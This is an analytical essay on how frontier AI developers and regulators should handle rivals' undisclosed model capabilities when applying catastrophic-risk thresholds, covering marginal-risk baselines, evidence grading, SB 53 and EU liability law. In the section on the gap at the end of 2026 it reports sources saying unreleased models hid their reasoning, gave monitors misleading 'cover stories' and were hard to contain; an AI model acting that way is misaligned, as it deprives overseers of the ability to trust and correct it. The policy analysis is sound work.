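# How Developers and Regulators Should Treat Undisclosed AI Capabilities When Applying Catastrophic-Risk Thresholds

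## What undisclosed capabilities are and why thresholds depend on them

An undisclosed capability is an ability of an AI model that its developer knows about but has not made public, even if the developer has told a regulator or another company. AI companies and lawmakers use thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability, to decide when a model needs stronger protection, a delay or a report to the authorities. Applying many of these thresholds requires comparing the new model with what already exists. Undisclosed capabilities complicate that comparison because the strongest existing models are often ones that few people outside the companies have seen.

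In a hypothetical case, Lab A is a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Its staff find that an unreleased model can take over a power grid's control software with almost no human help, and they tell no one outside the company. Lab B, a competitor, is about to release a similarly capable model. Lab B's own policy requires it to add strict protections if a new model would add significantly to the danger that existing models already pose.

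Lab B finds no model on the market that can attack a power grid, so it sees no particular reason to test its own model for that ability. If Lab A had disclosed that its model has the ability, Lab B would have had a reason to test, and the test might have shown that the release needs the strict protections. But someone at Lab B could also have used the disclosure to argue that the ability already exists elsewhere and that the release therefore adds little. Whether that argument is sound depends on what "already exists" means.

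### Thresholds, safeguards and two ways of counting risk

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires a specific response. Developers publish their thresholds and planned responses in policies called safety frameworks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine of them. These most often concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR quotes, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry when it gives a novice meaningfully more help towards making a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios'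 *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), so this wording may change.

California's Senate Bill 53, now law, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic risk" generally means a risk of mass death, very large economic damage or lasting loss of human control, though the statute has its own definition.

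When a model reaches a threshold, the usual response is to add safeguards, which are measures that limit misuse, theft or harmful behaviour. Examples include usage filters, limits on access, and security for the model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model). Under the OpenAI framework that METR quotes, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model at the "High" level. At the higher "Critical" level, it also needs them during development, even for a model it does not plan to release.

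Risk managers traditionally judge a risk by how severe and how likely the harm is. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI developers increasingly rely on marginal risk, which is the difference between the risk with a model and the risk in a chosen baseline situation. Absolute risk is the total risk, with nothing subtracted for what other models already make possible.

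As a hypothetical example, suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack on a power grid is 1 in 1,000 with the models now on sale, and Lab B's release would raise it to 4 in 1,000. The absolute risk after the release is 4 in 1,000, and the marginal risk is 3 in 1,000. If attackers already had a model as capable as Lab A's, and the chance was therefore 3.5 in 1,000 before the release and 4 in 1,000 after it, the absolute risk would be the same but the marginal risk would be only 0.5 in 1,000. In this example, though, Lab A keeps its model on its own computers, where attackers cannot reach it. An analyst who included that model in the baseline as if attackers could use it would report a marginal risk of 0.5 in 1,000, when the true figure is 3 in 1,000.

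*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the absolute size of an increase in risk rather than a percentage, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. The paper also notes that it is unclear whether the baseline should include competitors' systems.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes a rule like Lab B's for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A model that exceeds the best closed models would receive the most intensive evaluation before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. One at the same level would go through standardised evaluation, and one well below it would need only lighter measures. If Lab B's model were open-weight and slightly better than every closed model on the market, it would belong in the strictest class. If Lab A's hidden model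 were counted as part of the frontier, the same release would drop to the middle class, although nothing about Lab B's model or the world's attackers would have changed.

### Existence, knowledge and use

The phrase "already out there" runs together three separate matters: whether a capability exists, who knows of it, and who can use it.

The existence of a capability in one model suggests what current training methods can produce. If Lab A's model can attack a power grid, Lab B's may well be able to, even if nobody at Lab B has thought of trying. Knowledge of the capability determines who can respond, for example by running the right test or warning grid operators. Use of the capability determines how much it adds to present danger, and this can change while public knowledge stays the same. For example, a thief who copied Lab A's weights would gain the ability to attack grids without the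 public knowing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that the capabilities of the most advanced unreleased models may be especially hard to assess, and so may the catastrophic misuse that could follow their theft.

Lab A's staff are also users. Companies often use a model internally before releasing it, or instead of releasing it, which is called internal deployment. Unreleased models have already caused security incidents.

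The answers on knowledge and use combine into five common states.

| State of the capability | Who knows of it | Who can use it | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and usable | Everyone | Any customer | The mathematical ability of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September |
| Announced under restricted release | Everyone, at least in outline | Users whom the developer selects | The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, from 7 April |
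| Reported in confidence | The developer and a recipient who may not publish it | The developer, and sometimes the recipient for testing | Non-public information on internal models that four developers gave METR from February |
| Known only inside the company | Some of the developer's staff | The developer's staff | Probably Mythos Preview's hacking ability in its first weeks of internal use, from 24 February |
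| Present but not yet found | No one | Anyone with access who stumbles on it | None that anyone could name; Anthropic's doubts about its tests of "Model 2" come nearest |

Claude Mythos Preview moved through several of these states in under four months. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on tests of the model, wide internal use of an early version began on 24 February. Anthropic had first spent 24 hours checking whether the model was likely to damage company systems, a step it had never taken before. It also gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations. On 7 April it announced that Mythos Preview could, without human guidance, find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws still unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic withheld the model from general sale and offered it to organisations that maintain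 important software, for cybersecurity work only.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page names eleven launch partners and mentions more than 40 other organisations. The partners include Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and NVIDIA, which all belong to corporate groups with safety frameworks on METR's list. Some developers in roughly Lab B's position could therefore try the capability themselves, while others could only read about it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that Anthropic had widened access to more than 200 companies and governments by early June.

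Anthropic says in a footnote that its decision to restrict Mythos did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, and that it still judged catastrophic risk to be low. A competitor therefore cannot infer from a restricted release alone that a model has crossed a threshold. An announcement also does not establish how strong the ability is. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* found that cybersecurity experts agreed that Mythos mattered, but that not all of them accepted the most alarming claims.

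The invented pair had a rough counterpart that week. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cited a source who said OpenAI was finalising a similar model, also for a small set of companies. For some time before the announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI may each have been developing a capability without knowing how far the other had got.

A single model can be in two states at once. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced the broad release of Astra in September, it initially limited the model's most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers. Anyone filling in the table therefore has to assess each capability separately.

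The best-documented case of reporting in confidence is a pilot exercise that METR began in February. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text that the models write before they answer. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR published its report on 19 May. Before then, METR presumably knew things about each company that the other three did not, and this presumably remains true of whatever the report left out.

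Regulators have no right to a comparable view. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist or what those systems can do, yet they need that information to begin the oversight that could compel its disclosure. This information gap may grow. In interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear view on whether companies would release models able to do AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment. One participant thought that companies would hold back their largest models and sell cheaper ones trained on the large models' output. The sample is small, and other participants pointed to factors that work against secrecy, such as commercial pressure,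 leaks and a culture of boasting.

The last row of the table is the hardest to deal with, because a threshold triggers a response only after someone has found the ability. In August Anthropic described "Model 2", a model that its staff used heavily and that it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company acknowledging that it was less confident in its assessment than before, since its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. Once a model scores near the top of every test, further abilities don't show up in the results. Anthropic was therefore less able to rule out a hidden dangerous ability in Model 2, though this does not show that the model had one.

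### The gap at the end of 2026

The broadest claim about the gap between released and unreleased models comes from an Axios article published on 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that both had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some wanted to stop training new models altogether.

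All of that comes from people whom Mills does not name. They also said that rapid advances in reasoning had made the models difficult or even impossible to contain during internal testing, that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave human monitors a misleading "cover story", and that employees feared executives would put profit before safety. Two dozen is a large number of sources for such a story, but the article does not specify how many came from each company or how many had worked with the models directly. It also gives no test score by which to measure "far more powerful". Lab B could treat the article as a reason to examine its own model more closely, but could not take a figure from it for a baseline.

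Both companies answered on the record. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work. Neither spokesperson confirmed or disputed the size of the gap. International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that the Axios report contains no specific response from executives to the fear about profits.

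Named people and company documents support part of this picture. In August, Axios reported, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning behaviour that departs from what their developers intend. Anthropic's account of Model 2 confirms that the company had an internal model that appeared stronger than its best released one, though it described the improvement as smaller than the earlier jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. That was three months before the Axios story, and both companies may have trained stronger models since.

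The most open evidence comes from mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI published results from what its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls an "internal frontier model". Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, including solutions to hundreds of open questions. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a service it sells. The company said it was working to release the model but gave no date, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* noted.

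OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the company had already shared a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős in May, which it found while evaluating an unreleased model. Mills also reports that one of Anthropic's mathematicians, working with an unreleased research version of Claude, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

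The October collection is less certain evidence than its size suggests. Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, but others do not, and OpenAI accepts that some of those may contain errors. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that the independent panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings, and that the company had not published the model's name or its prompts. Even if many of the unchecked proofs fail, the rest would still be strong evidence of a mathematical ability that outsiders could read about but not use. In the table above, this ability is closest to restricted release, with no outside users admitted yet.

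Mathematical skill is weaker evidence about dangerous abilities. Skill at proofs may go along with skill at finding software flaws, but nobody can infer the second from the first. Mathematical skill is also unusually easy to reveal without releasing the model, since a reader can check a proof in Lean without access to the system that wrote it. Lab A has no such option for the attack on the power grid, because a demonstration detailed enough to convince Lab B might come close to a set of instructions.

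## Deciding whether another developer's unpublished finding counts as known

Whether a rival's unpublished finding counts as known to a developer depends on how the developer heard of it and what the developer wants to do with it. A rumour can justify running a test but still be far too weak to cite in a safety report. A court can also sometimes treat a company as having known something that nobody in the company knew.

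### Grading the evidence

If Lab B hears of Lab A's finding, someone at Lab B should first restate it as a claim that a test could confirm or refute, giving the model, the ability and the conditions. For example, "Lab A's unreleased model took over a copy of a grid operator's control software in under a day, without human help" gives testers much more to work with than "Lab A's new model is dangerous". The same person should then record how the news arrived, since that largely determines how far Lab B can rely on it. Five grades cover most cases.

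The best evidence is a published test by someone independent of Lab A, with enough detail about the method for others to repeat it. Lab B may then treat the ability as established in Lab A's model, cite the result in its own risk assessment and copy the test. The computer-checkable proofs that OpenAI published in October come close to this standard, because any reader can run the check. Even good tests can mislead when their results are not comparable. A model that succeeds in 1% of single attempts will succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts about 63% of the time, so two honest testers could report 1% and 63% for the same ability. Results also depend on which tools the model had, whether the testers switched off its usage filters, and whether anyone was defending the simulated network.

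The developer is often the only source, as it was for most readers of Anthropic's April announcement about Mythos. Such a claim is a good reason for Lab B to test its own model and ask for the method, but a poor basis for a numerical estimate. Developers have reasons to exaggerate, since a frightening model also impresses investors and customers, and reasons to conceal anything that might prompt a regulator to step in. An admission that hurts the company, such as one that its own safeguards failed, deserves more trust than a claim that makes it look good.

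Confidential information may come from Lab A, a government institute or a testing organisation that works with both companies. It can be better evidence than a public claim, because the person sharing it may have read the raw test logs. Lab B may brief the few people who need to know, run the test and act on the result. It should not publicly justify a decision by the confidential information alone, because no outsider could check it, but it can publish what it then found in its own model. The weakness of this grade is that the sender chooses what to share and the recipient cannot check it with others. A rival could also send a false alarm to delay a release.

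Press reports from unnamed sources, such as the Axios report on employees' fears, justify less action. The sources may have a grievance, or may be repeating what colleagues told them. Several articles may also rely on the same two or three people, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Lab B can still bring forward a test it had already planned and question the company.

Sometimes Lab B's analysts infer an ability in Lab A's model from trends alone, with no report about the model itself. They might reason that each of Lab A's last three models was much better at hacking than the one before, so the next one can probably attack a grid. That is enough to budget for a test in advance, but not to support any statement about Lab A, because a trend describes an average over many tasks and a particular ability can arrive much earlier or later than the trend suggests. Trends also become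 hard to read once models score near the top of the tests, as happened with Anthropic's Model 2.

### How much the news should change Lab B's estimate

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much a piece of news should change the estimated odds that a claim is true. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the news would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

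Suppose Lab B thinks there is a 10% chance that its own model could attack a power grid. A testing organisation then tells Lab B in confidence, with Lab A's permission, that Lab A's model can do it. Lab B thinks it had a 40% chance of hearing such news by now if models at this level generally have the ability, and a 10% chance if they generally lack it, since Lab A's model might be an exception or the test might be faulty. The news is therefore four times as likely if models at this level generally have the ability. This raises the odds that Lab B's model has it from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of about 31%.

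Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 developers in Lab B's position, 100 would have a model with the ability, and 40 of those would hear the news. The other 900 would have a model without it, and 90 of those would hear the news. So 130 developers would hear the news, and 40 of them, or 31%, would have a model with the ability.

Weaker evidence has a lower likelihood ratio. Suppose the news came from an article with unnamed sources, and Lab B thinks such an article had a 20% chance of appearing even if Lab A had found nothing. The chance of seeing the news is then 52% if models at this level have the ability and 28% if they don't. The ratio falls from 4 to about 1.9, and Lab B's estimate rises only to 17%. Counting one source as two makes the estimate too high. If Lab B heard the confidential account twice, by different routes but from the same test, and multiplied its odds by four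 each time, its estimate would reach 64%, even though it learned nothing new from the second account.

The calculation also assumes that Lab B's model is typical of its level. If only 80% of such models had the ability when it was common, and 2% had it when it was rare, Lab B would still start from about 10% but end at 26%. Lab B should use an even lower figure if it trained its model on very different data from Lab A's, though it will rarely know what data Lab A used.

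Whether 31% justifies a test depends on the cost of the test and of missing the ability. For example, if a proper grid test costs $500,000 and releasing a model with the ability carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $4 billion loss, finding the ability first averts an expected loss of $4 million. At a 10% chance that the model has the ability, the test is worth $400,000 on average, slightly less than it costs. At 31%, it is worth about $1.2 million. If the possible loss were larger, Lab B should have run the test before it heard the news, and the news would only raise the test's priority.

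A clean result would reassure Lab B less than it might expect. Suppose the test detects the ability in 80% of the models that have it and gives a false alarm in 5% of those that don't. After the news about Lab A, a clean result would lower Lab B's estimate from 31% to about 9%, roughly where it was before the news. Without the news, the same result would have lowered the estimate to about 2%. A positive result after the news would raise it from 31% to 88%.

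The same news is a poor reason for Lab B to relax its safeguards. To relax one, Lab B would need reason to believe that attackers can already do without its model what they could do with it. Lab A's finding is evidence about what models can do, and it has tripled the chance that Lab B's own model is dangerous, but it is not evidence that attackers can use Lab A's model, which is stored on Lab A's computers. The finding would justify relaxing a safeguard only if it is real, outsiders can use Lab A's model, and Lab B's model would offer them nothing further. If Lab B put those chances at 70%, 5% and 50%, each given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be less than 2%.

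Acting on a false report is also more dangerous when Lab B loosens its protections than when it runs tests. Unnecessary testing would use up $500,000 and some weeks, but Lab B may not be able to undo the harm from loosening its protections, especially if it has published the model's weights. A developer that could loosen its safeguards because of a rival's unsupported claim would also have a commercial reason to believe any such claim.

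### Actual, expected and attributed knowledge

A legal dispute after an accident would depend less on Lab B's percentages than on what the company knew, and "knew" can mean three things. Actual knowledge is what the company's people had learned. Expected knowledge, which lawyers call constructive knowledge, is what a careful developer would have discovered with the means available to it. Attributed knowledge is what the law treats a company as knowing, even if neither it nor any careful competitor knew it.

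Lab A has actual knowledge of its finding from the day its staff see the result. Lab B has none until it receives the confidential account. It then has actual knowledge that a credible account exists, but does not yet know whether the account is true or whether its own model has the ability.

What a developer can be expected to know depends on what was public. After Anthropic's April announcement about Mythos, no frontier developer could plausibly claim to be unaware that a model might hack autonomously. A careful developer with a model as capable as Mythos would test for this. Lab B could therefore be expected to know what such a test would have shown about its own model, even if it had heard nothing about Lab A's model.

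These distinctions matter for California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025) and bases its framework and reporting duties on a definition of catastrophic risk. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the definition, which begins with "a foreseeable and material risk" arising from a frontier developer's use of a model. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying property worth over $1 billion. Mayer Brown (2025) lists the three kinds of incident that count: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it escapes the control of its developer or user; or it acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. An attack on a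 power grid by Lab B's model would fit the cyberattack category if it did enough damage.

The definition does not specify who must be able to foresee the risk. If only actual knowledge counted, a developer that ran no tests would have no foreseeable risks, and the law would reward it for not testing. American courts usually ask what a reasonable person in the same position would have anticipated, which corresponds to expected knowledge. On that reading, Lab B's risk becomes foreseeable when it receives the confidential account, or earlier if a careful developer would already have tested. The word "foreseeable" does not support treating Lab B as if it knew a secret it had no way to learn.

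"Foreseeable" is also an easier standard to meet than some alternatives. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts it with the version of New York's RAISE Act then under discussion, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. If there is a 31% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and a smaller chance that anyone then misuses it, the resulting harm could be foreseeable without being probable in the ordinary sense.

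SB 53 also excludes some risks from the definition, including those from information in a model's output that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source "other than a foundation model". A California State Assembly committee analysis describes the exclusion in the same terms. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks; frontier models are the largest of them.) Lab A's secret finding does not qualify, because it is not public and its source is a foundation model. Even if Lab A sold its model to the public, the exclusion would not cover information available only from that model. Lab B therefore cannot claim the exclusion on the ground that a rival's chatbot already gives the same answers.

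A harder case would arise if Lab A's staff published a paper containing attack instructions that their model had written. Readers would then get the instructions from a journal rather than a foundation model. The exclusion's wording favours excluding the instructions, because it concerns the source from which information is accessible, but its apparent purpose of stopping developers from pointing to one another's models favours counting them. In any case, the exclusion covers only information. If Lab B's model could carry out the attack itself, that would be conduct, and a published description of the attack would not take it outside the definition.

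### Unpublished research in European product-liability law

European courts were dealing with obscure and secret knowledge long before frontier models existed. Under the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, a person injured by a defective product did not have to prove that its producer had been careless. The producer could escape liability by proving that the defect could not have been discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge when the product went into circulation. Lawyers call this the development risks defence.

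In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice considered which knowledge counts when deciding a producer's liability. The European Commission had complained that, under British law, liability depended only on what a producer of similar goods "might be expected to have discovered", which in its view turned strict liability into liability for negligence. The Court dismissed the complaint because the Commission had not shown that British judges would read the law that way. It held that the relevant knowledge includes the most advanced in any industry, and that the law presumes the producer has it, whatever the producer actually knew. But the knowledge must have been "accessible" when the product went into circulation. The Court expected difficulties in interpreting "accessible" and left national courts to resolve them.

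Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro gave the Court an independent opinion before it ruled, and later judges have relied on his account of accessibility. The English High Court quoted it at length in *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001). Tesauro compared an American researcher's study in an international English-language journal with similar work by an academic in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a local journal that never left the region. He thought it unreasonable to hold a European manufacturer liable for missing the Manchurian study. But he also thought that when knowledge does circulate, a single isolated opinion that a product is dangerous is enough to make the risk foreseeable, even if the rest of the field disagrees. By that standard, Lab B could not ignore one published report of a grid attack just because most experts doubted it.

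The English case is closer still to Lab A's situation. Mr Justice Burton found Manchuria a confusing example, since a producer might well be expected to follow research there if the region were famous for the product. He suggested that the real equivalent was unpublished research kept inside a particular company's laboratory, which is what Lab A's finding is. But the case did not require him to decide the point, so his remark is persuasive at most.

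The point he did decide is less favourable to Lab B. According to Legal Guide's *Product Liability II*, which includes the judgment, 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products. Specialists had known since at least the 1970s that some donated blood, between 1% and 3% by British estimates, carried the infection. The blood authorities argued that the development risks defence should still protect them because they could not have discovered the infection in a particular bag, but they lost. i-law's *Liability for defective blood products* summarises the ruling as barring the defence once a producer knows of the defect, or should have known of it through accessible information. If courts treated AI models the same way, Lab B could not rely on the fact that its tests had missed the ability in its own model, once it was common knowledge that models at that level sometimes have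 it. National courts have not been unanimous, though. In a 1999 Dutch case that Burton discussed, a patient had received HIV-infected blood from a donor infected too recently for any test to detect the virus. The court held that the blood was defective, but the claim failed because of the development risks defence.

Online search has since weakened the Manchurian excuse. A commentary on Mondaq, written before mid-2019, argued that anyone can now find and machine-translate a Chinese journal in seconds, and that it is harder to pick out the valid results from the many unreplicated ones. Developers following public claims about AI models have much the same problem. But online search does not make Lab A's internal records easier to find.

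The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 law for products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product and keeps the defence in similar words. Since neither directive's article on the defence includes the word "accessible", courts will presumably carry the 1997 reading over. An important change for AI is that the relevant knowledge can now include what emerges while the product remains within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can still supply software updates has control. Suppose Lab B releases a model in January, Lab A publishes its finding in March, and Lab B's model causes an injury in June. Lab B probably could not defend itself by showing that the finding was unknown in January.

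The comparison with AI thresholds is imperfect in several ways. Product liability compensates individuals after an injury, while a threshold is supposed to prevent one. The 2024 directive does not cover property used only for professional purposes, so a grid operator could not claim under it for wrecked equipment. The Manchurian academic had published his work and was obscure by accident, whereas Lab A is deliberately hiding its result from one of the companies that most needs it. The directive would let a claimant suing Lab B ask a court to order Lab B to disclose evidence, but the court could not use that power against Lab A, which would not be a party to the case.

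The science also differs. Every infected bag contains the same hepatitis C virus, whereas Lab A's finding concerns a different product from Lab B's and only raises the chance that Lab B's model has a similar ability. But Lab B doesn't need Lab A's paper in the way that a European manufacturer might have needed the Manchurian one, because it can often repeat the experiment on its own model. The defence depends on whether accessible knowledge made discovery possible, so if published testing methods would have revealed the ability, Lab A's secrecy would not help Lab B.

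### Unpublished applications in patent law

European patent law requires an invention to be new and to involve an inventive step, meaning that it would not have been obvious to a skilled person. It treats unpublished applications differently under each requirement. Suppose one company files a European application for a device in January, a second company files for the same device in June, and the patent office publishes the January application the following year. Under Article 54 of the European Patent Convention, the January application counts against the novelty of the June one, even though the second company could not have read it. Under Article 56, the office disregards the January application when it judges inventive step. The novelty rule exists to prevent two patents on the same invention, so the order of filing matters. Inventive step depends on what a skilled person could have worked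 out in June, when the January application was still secret.

The same distinction applies to Lab A's finding. An investigator looking back after an accident could properly use it to help judge whether models at this level can attack a power grid, whatever Lab B knew. The investigator should not use it to judge whether Lab B was careless, unless Lab B had heard of the finding or should have discovered the ability itself.

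Patent law makes much less allowance for obscurity once something is public. A British judgment on WIPO Lex describes a 2009 first-instance ruling that several claims of a patent on wound-treatment equipment were invalid because of a short article in Russian. Tesauro's Manchurian journal would probably have counted as public too.

The patent comparison depends on an office that receives each application, records its date and later publishes it. If an applicant withdraws in time to prevent publication, the application never counts against anyone. No comparable office holds a dated copy of Lab A's finding, and Lab A may never publish it. Patent examiners also have two written descriptions to compare, whereas Lab A and Lab B might test what they both call "attacking a grid" so differently that nobody could tell whether they had found the same thing.

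### Whether knowledge should count across the whole industry

A stricter rule would treat every frontier developer as knowing what any of them knows. The main argument for it is that a rule based on actual knowledge favours the company that investigates least. Lab B could cancel its grid test, decline confidential briefings and discourage its staff from reading about rivals' models, then truthfully say after an accident that it had not known. Under an industry-wide rule, ignorance would be no defence, so developers would have reason to test widely and to press each other for findings.

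The drafters of the 1985 directive considered something similar. The European Commission's first proposal, quoted in *A v National Blood Authority*, would have made producers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. In May 1979 the Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, warned that insurance against such risks would probably be expensive and could discourage innovation. That September the Commission argued that excluding these risks from liability would make consumers "bear the risk of the unknown". The final directive included a defence for undiscoverable defects but allowed member states to remove it.

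For AI, there is a stronger objection than insurance costs to an industry-wide rule that treats one lab's finding as known to all. Lab B cannot act on what it cannot learn, and it has no general right to learn what Lab A knows. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad American requirement for developers to publicly disclose alarming new capabilities before they have caused concrete harm. The rule would therefore hold Lab B responsible for findings that Lab A kept secret. Lab A might gain from secrecy, since each undisclosed finding would add to its competitors' legal exposure. Lab B's best protection would then be to hire away Lab A's staff or spy on it, which would do little for anyone's security.

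The objection is convincing about Lab A's secret result, but not about knowledge that Lab B could have gained from public sources or by testing its own model. The accessibility test draws roughly the same line. Wilful ignorance calls for a narrower rule, under which a developer that deliberately avoids a piece of information counts as having it. Lab B should count as knowing the contents of a briefing from Lab A that it refused so that it could later deny knowledge, but not the contents of one that nobody offered.

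Lab B should also have to prove what it did to find out, just as a producer has to prove the development risks defence. A dated record of each piece of news, its grade and the decision that followed would usually be enough. Suppose the record shows that the confidential account arrived on 1 March and that Lab B released its model on 1 June without a grid test. Lab B had actual knowledge of the account, so it should be responsible for whatever a competent test in those three months would have found in its own model, but not for details of Lab A's result that the account left out.

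## Choosing what a model's risk is compared with

Suppose Lab B runs the grid test and finds that its own model has the ability. It still has to work out how much danger a release would add, which depends on the baseline it chooses. Suppose an attacker who tries to take over a grid's control software would succeed 2% of the time with the tools of 2023, 6% with the best model on the market, 15% with Lab A's secret model, and 16% with Lab B's new model if it were released without safeguards. The release would then add 14 percentage points compared with the 2023 tools, 10 compared with the best model on the market, and 1 compared with Lab A's secret model. If Lab B's policy allowed a rise of no more than 5 points, the release would pass only if the baseline included Lab A's secret model.

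Lab B could avoid choosing a comparison by judging total risk alone, but total risk is hard to estimate. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that catastrophes are rare, depend on circumstances and offer little evidence. A comparison can be informative even when nobody trusts the underlying probabilities. For example, testers can see whether volunteers with the new model get further into a simulated grid than volunteers without it, even if the simulation is easier than a real attack.

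### Five possible baselines

With a no-AI baseline, Lab B would compare its model with search engines, textbooks and ordinary hacking software. The attacker's chance would then start a little below 2%, because chatbots were already on sale in 2023. Rivals' releases can't change this baseline, although it shifts slowly as ordinary software improves.

A baseline fixed at a past year removes that movement too. OpenAI's "High" level in biology and chemistry, for example, uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. But a year alone does not determine which tools count. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Chen and Alaga, 2025) gives 2023-level technology as an example of a world without modern AI systems, while Williams and colleagues mention a baseline of models available in 2023. An analyst who assumes that the hypothetical attacker already has a 2023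 chatbot will find a smaller rise in risk than one who doesn't, so a policy with a fixed year should also list the tools the baseline includes.

Using the best publicly available model as the baseline gives the 10-point figure. This baseline comes closest to measuring what a release changes for attackers, provided Lab B tests the public model as attackers would use it, with its usage filters on and using known tricks to get around them. The baseline rises whenever anyone releases a stronger or less protected model.

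A developer can also compare a model with its own previous one, as the UK's AI Security Institute did when it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. If Lab B's last model gave the attacker a 5% chance, its new one adds 11 percentage points. This comparison is a poor guide to actual danger, because a company that had fallen far behind would report a large rise merely for catching up, but it is more useful for deciding when to test again. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends retesting the affected parts of a model after any material change, for example in its training data, tool use or method of release.

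Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison. To decide whether a new version of a model needs a full assessment of dangerous abilities, Google compares it with the last version that had one. If Google compared each version only with the one before, many small improvements could add up to a large one without triggering an assessment.

Finally, Lab B could compare its model with the best one anywhere, including secret models, which gives the 1-point figure. It could also include models that its competitors will probably build. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that including those future models could lead each company to behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

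Chen and Alaga sort these possibilities into two groups. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models "already available", which on an ordinary reading excludes Lab A's. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently specify which kind they used. This makes companies' reports hard to compare. If one company reported that its model added 14 points and another that its model added 10, the two models could be equally dangerous but measured against different baselines.

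### Why a secret model should not lower the figure

Lab B's release would raise the chance of success from 6% to 16%, or 10 points, for an attacker with no access to Lab A's model. The 1-point rise applies only to attackers who already have Lab A's model.

Lab B might reply that Lab A's model could have leaked. If there is a 10% chance that the attacker has stolen it, the attacker's average chance before the release is 90% of 6% plus 10% of 15%, or 6.9%. After the release it is 16% whether or not the theft happened, so the expected rise is 9.1 points. To bring the expected rise down to 5 points, Lab B would have to put the chance of theft at about 56%. If it believed that, it should warn Lab A and the authorities before considering a release.

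Even 9.1 points is probably too low, because a 10% chance that somebody has stolen the model doesn't give every attacker a 10% chance of having it. If there are 100 equally active groups and a 10% chance that exactly one of them has the model, the average rise across all 100 is 9.99 points.

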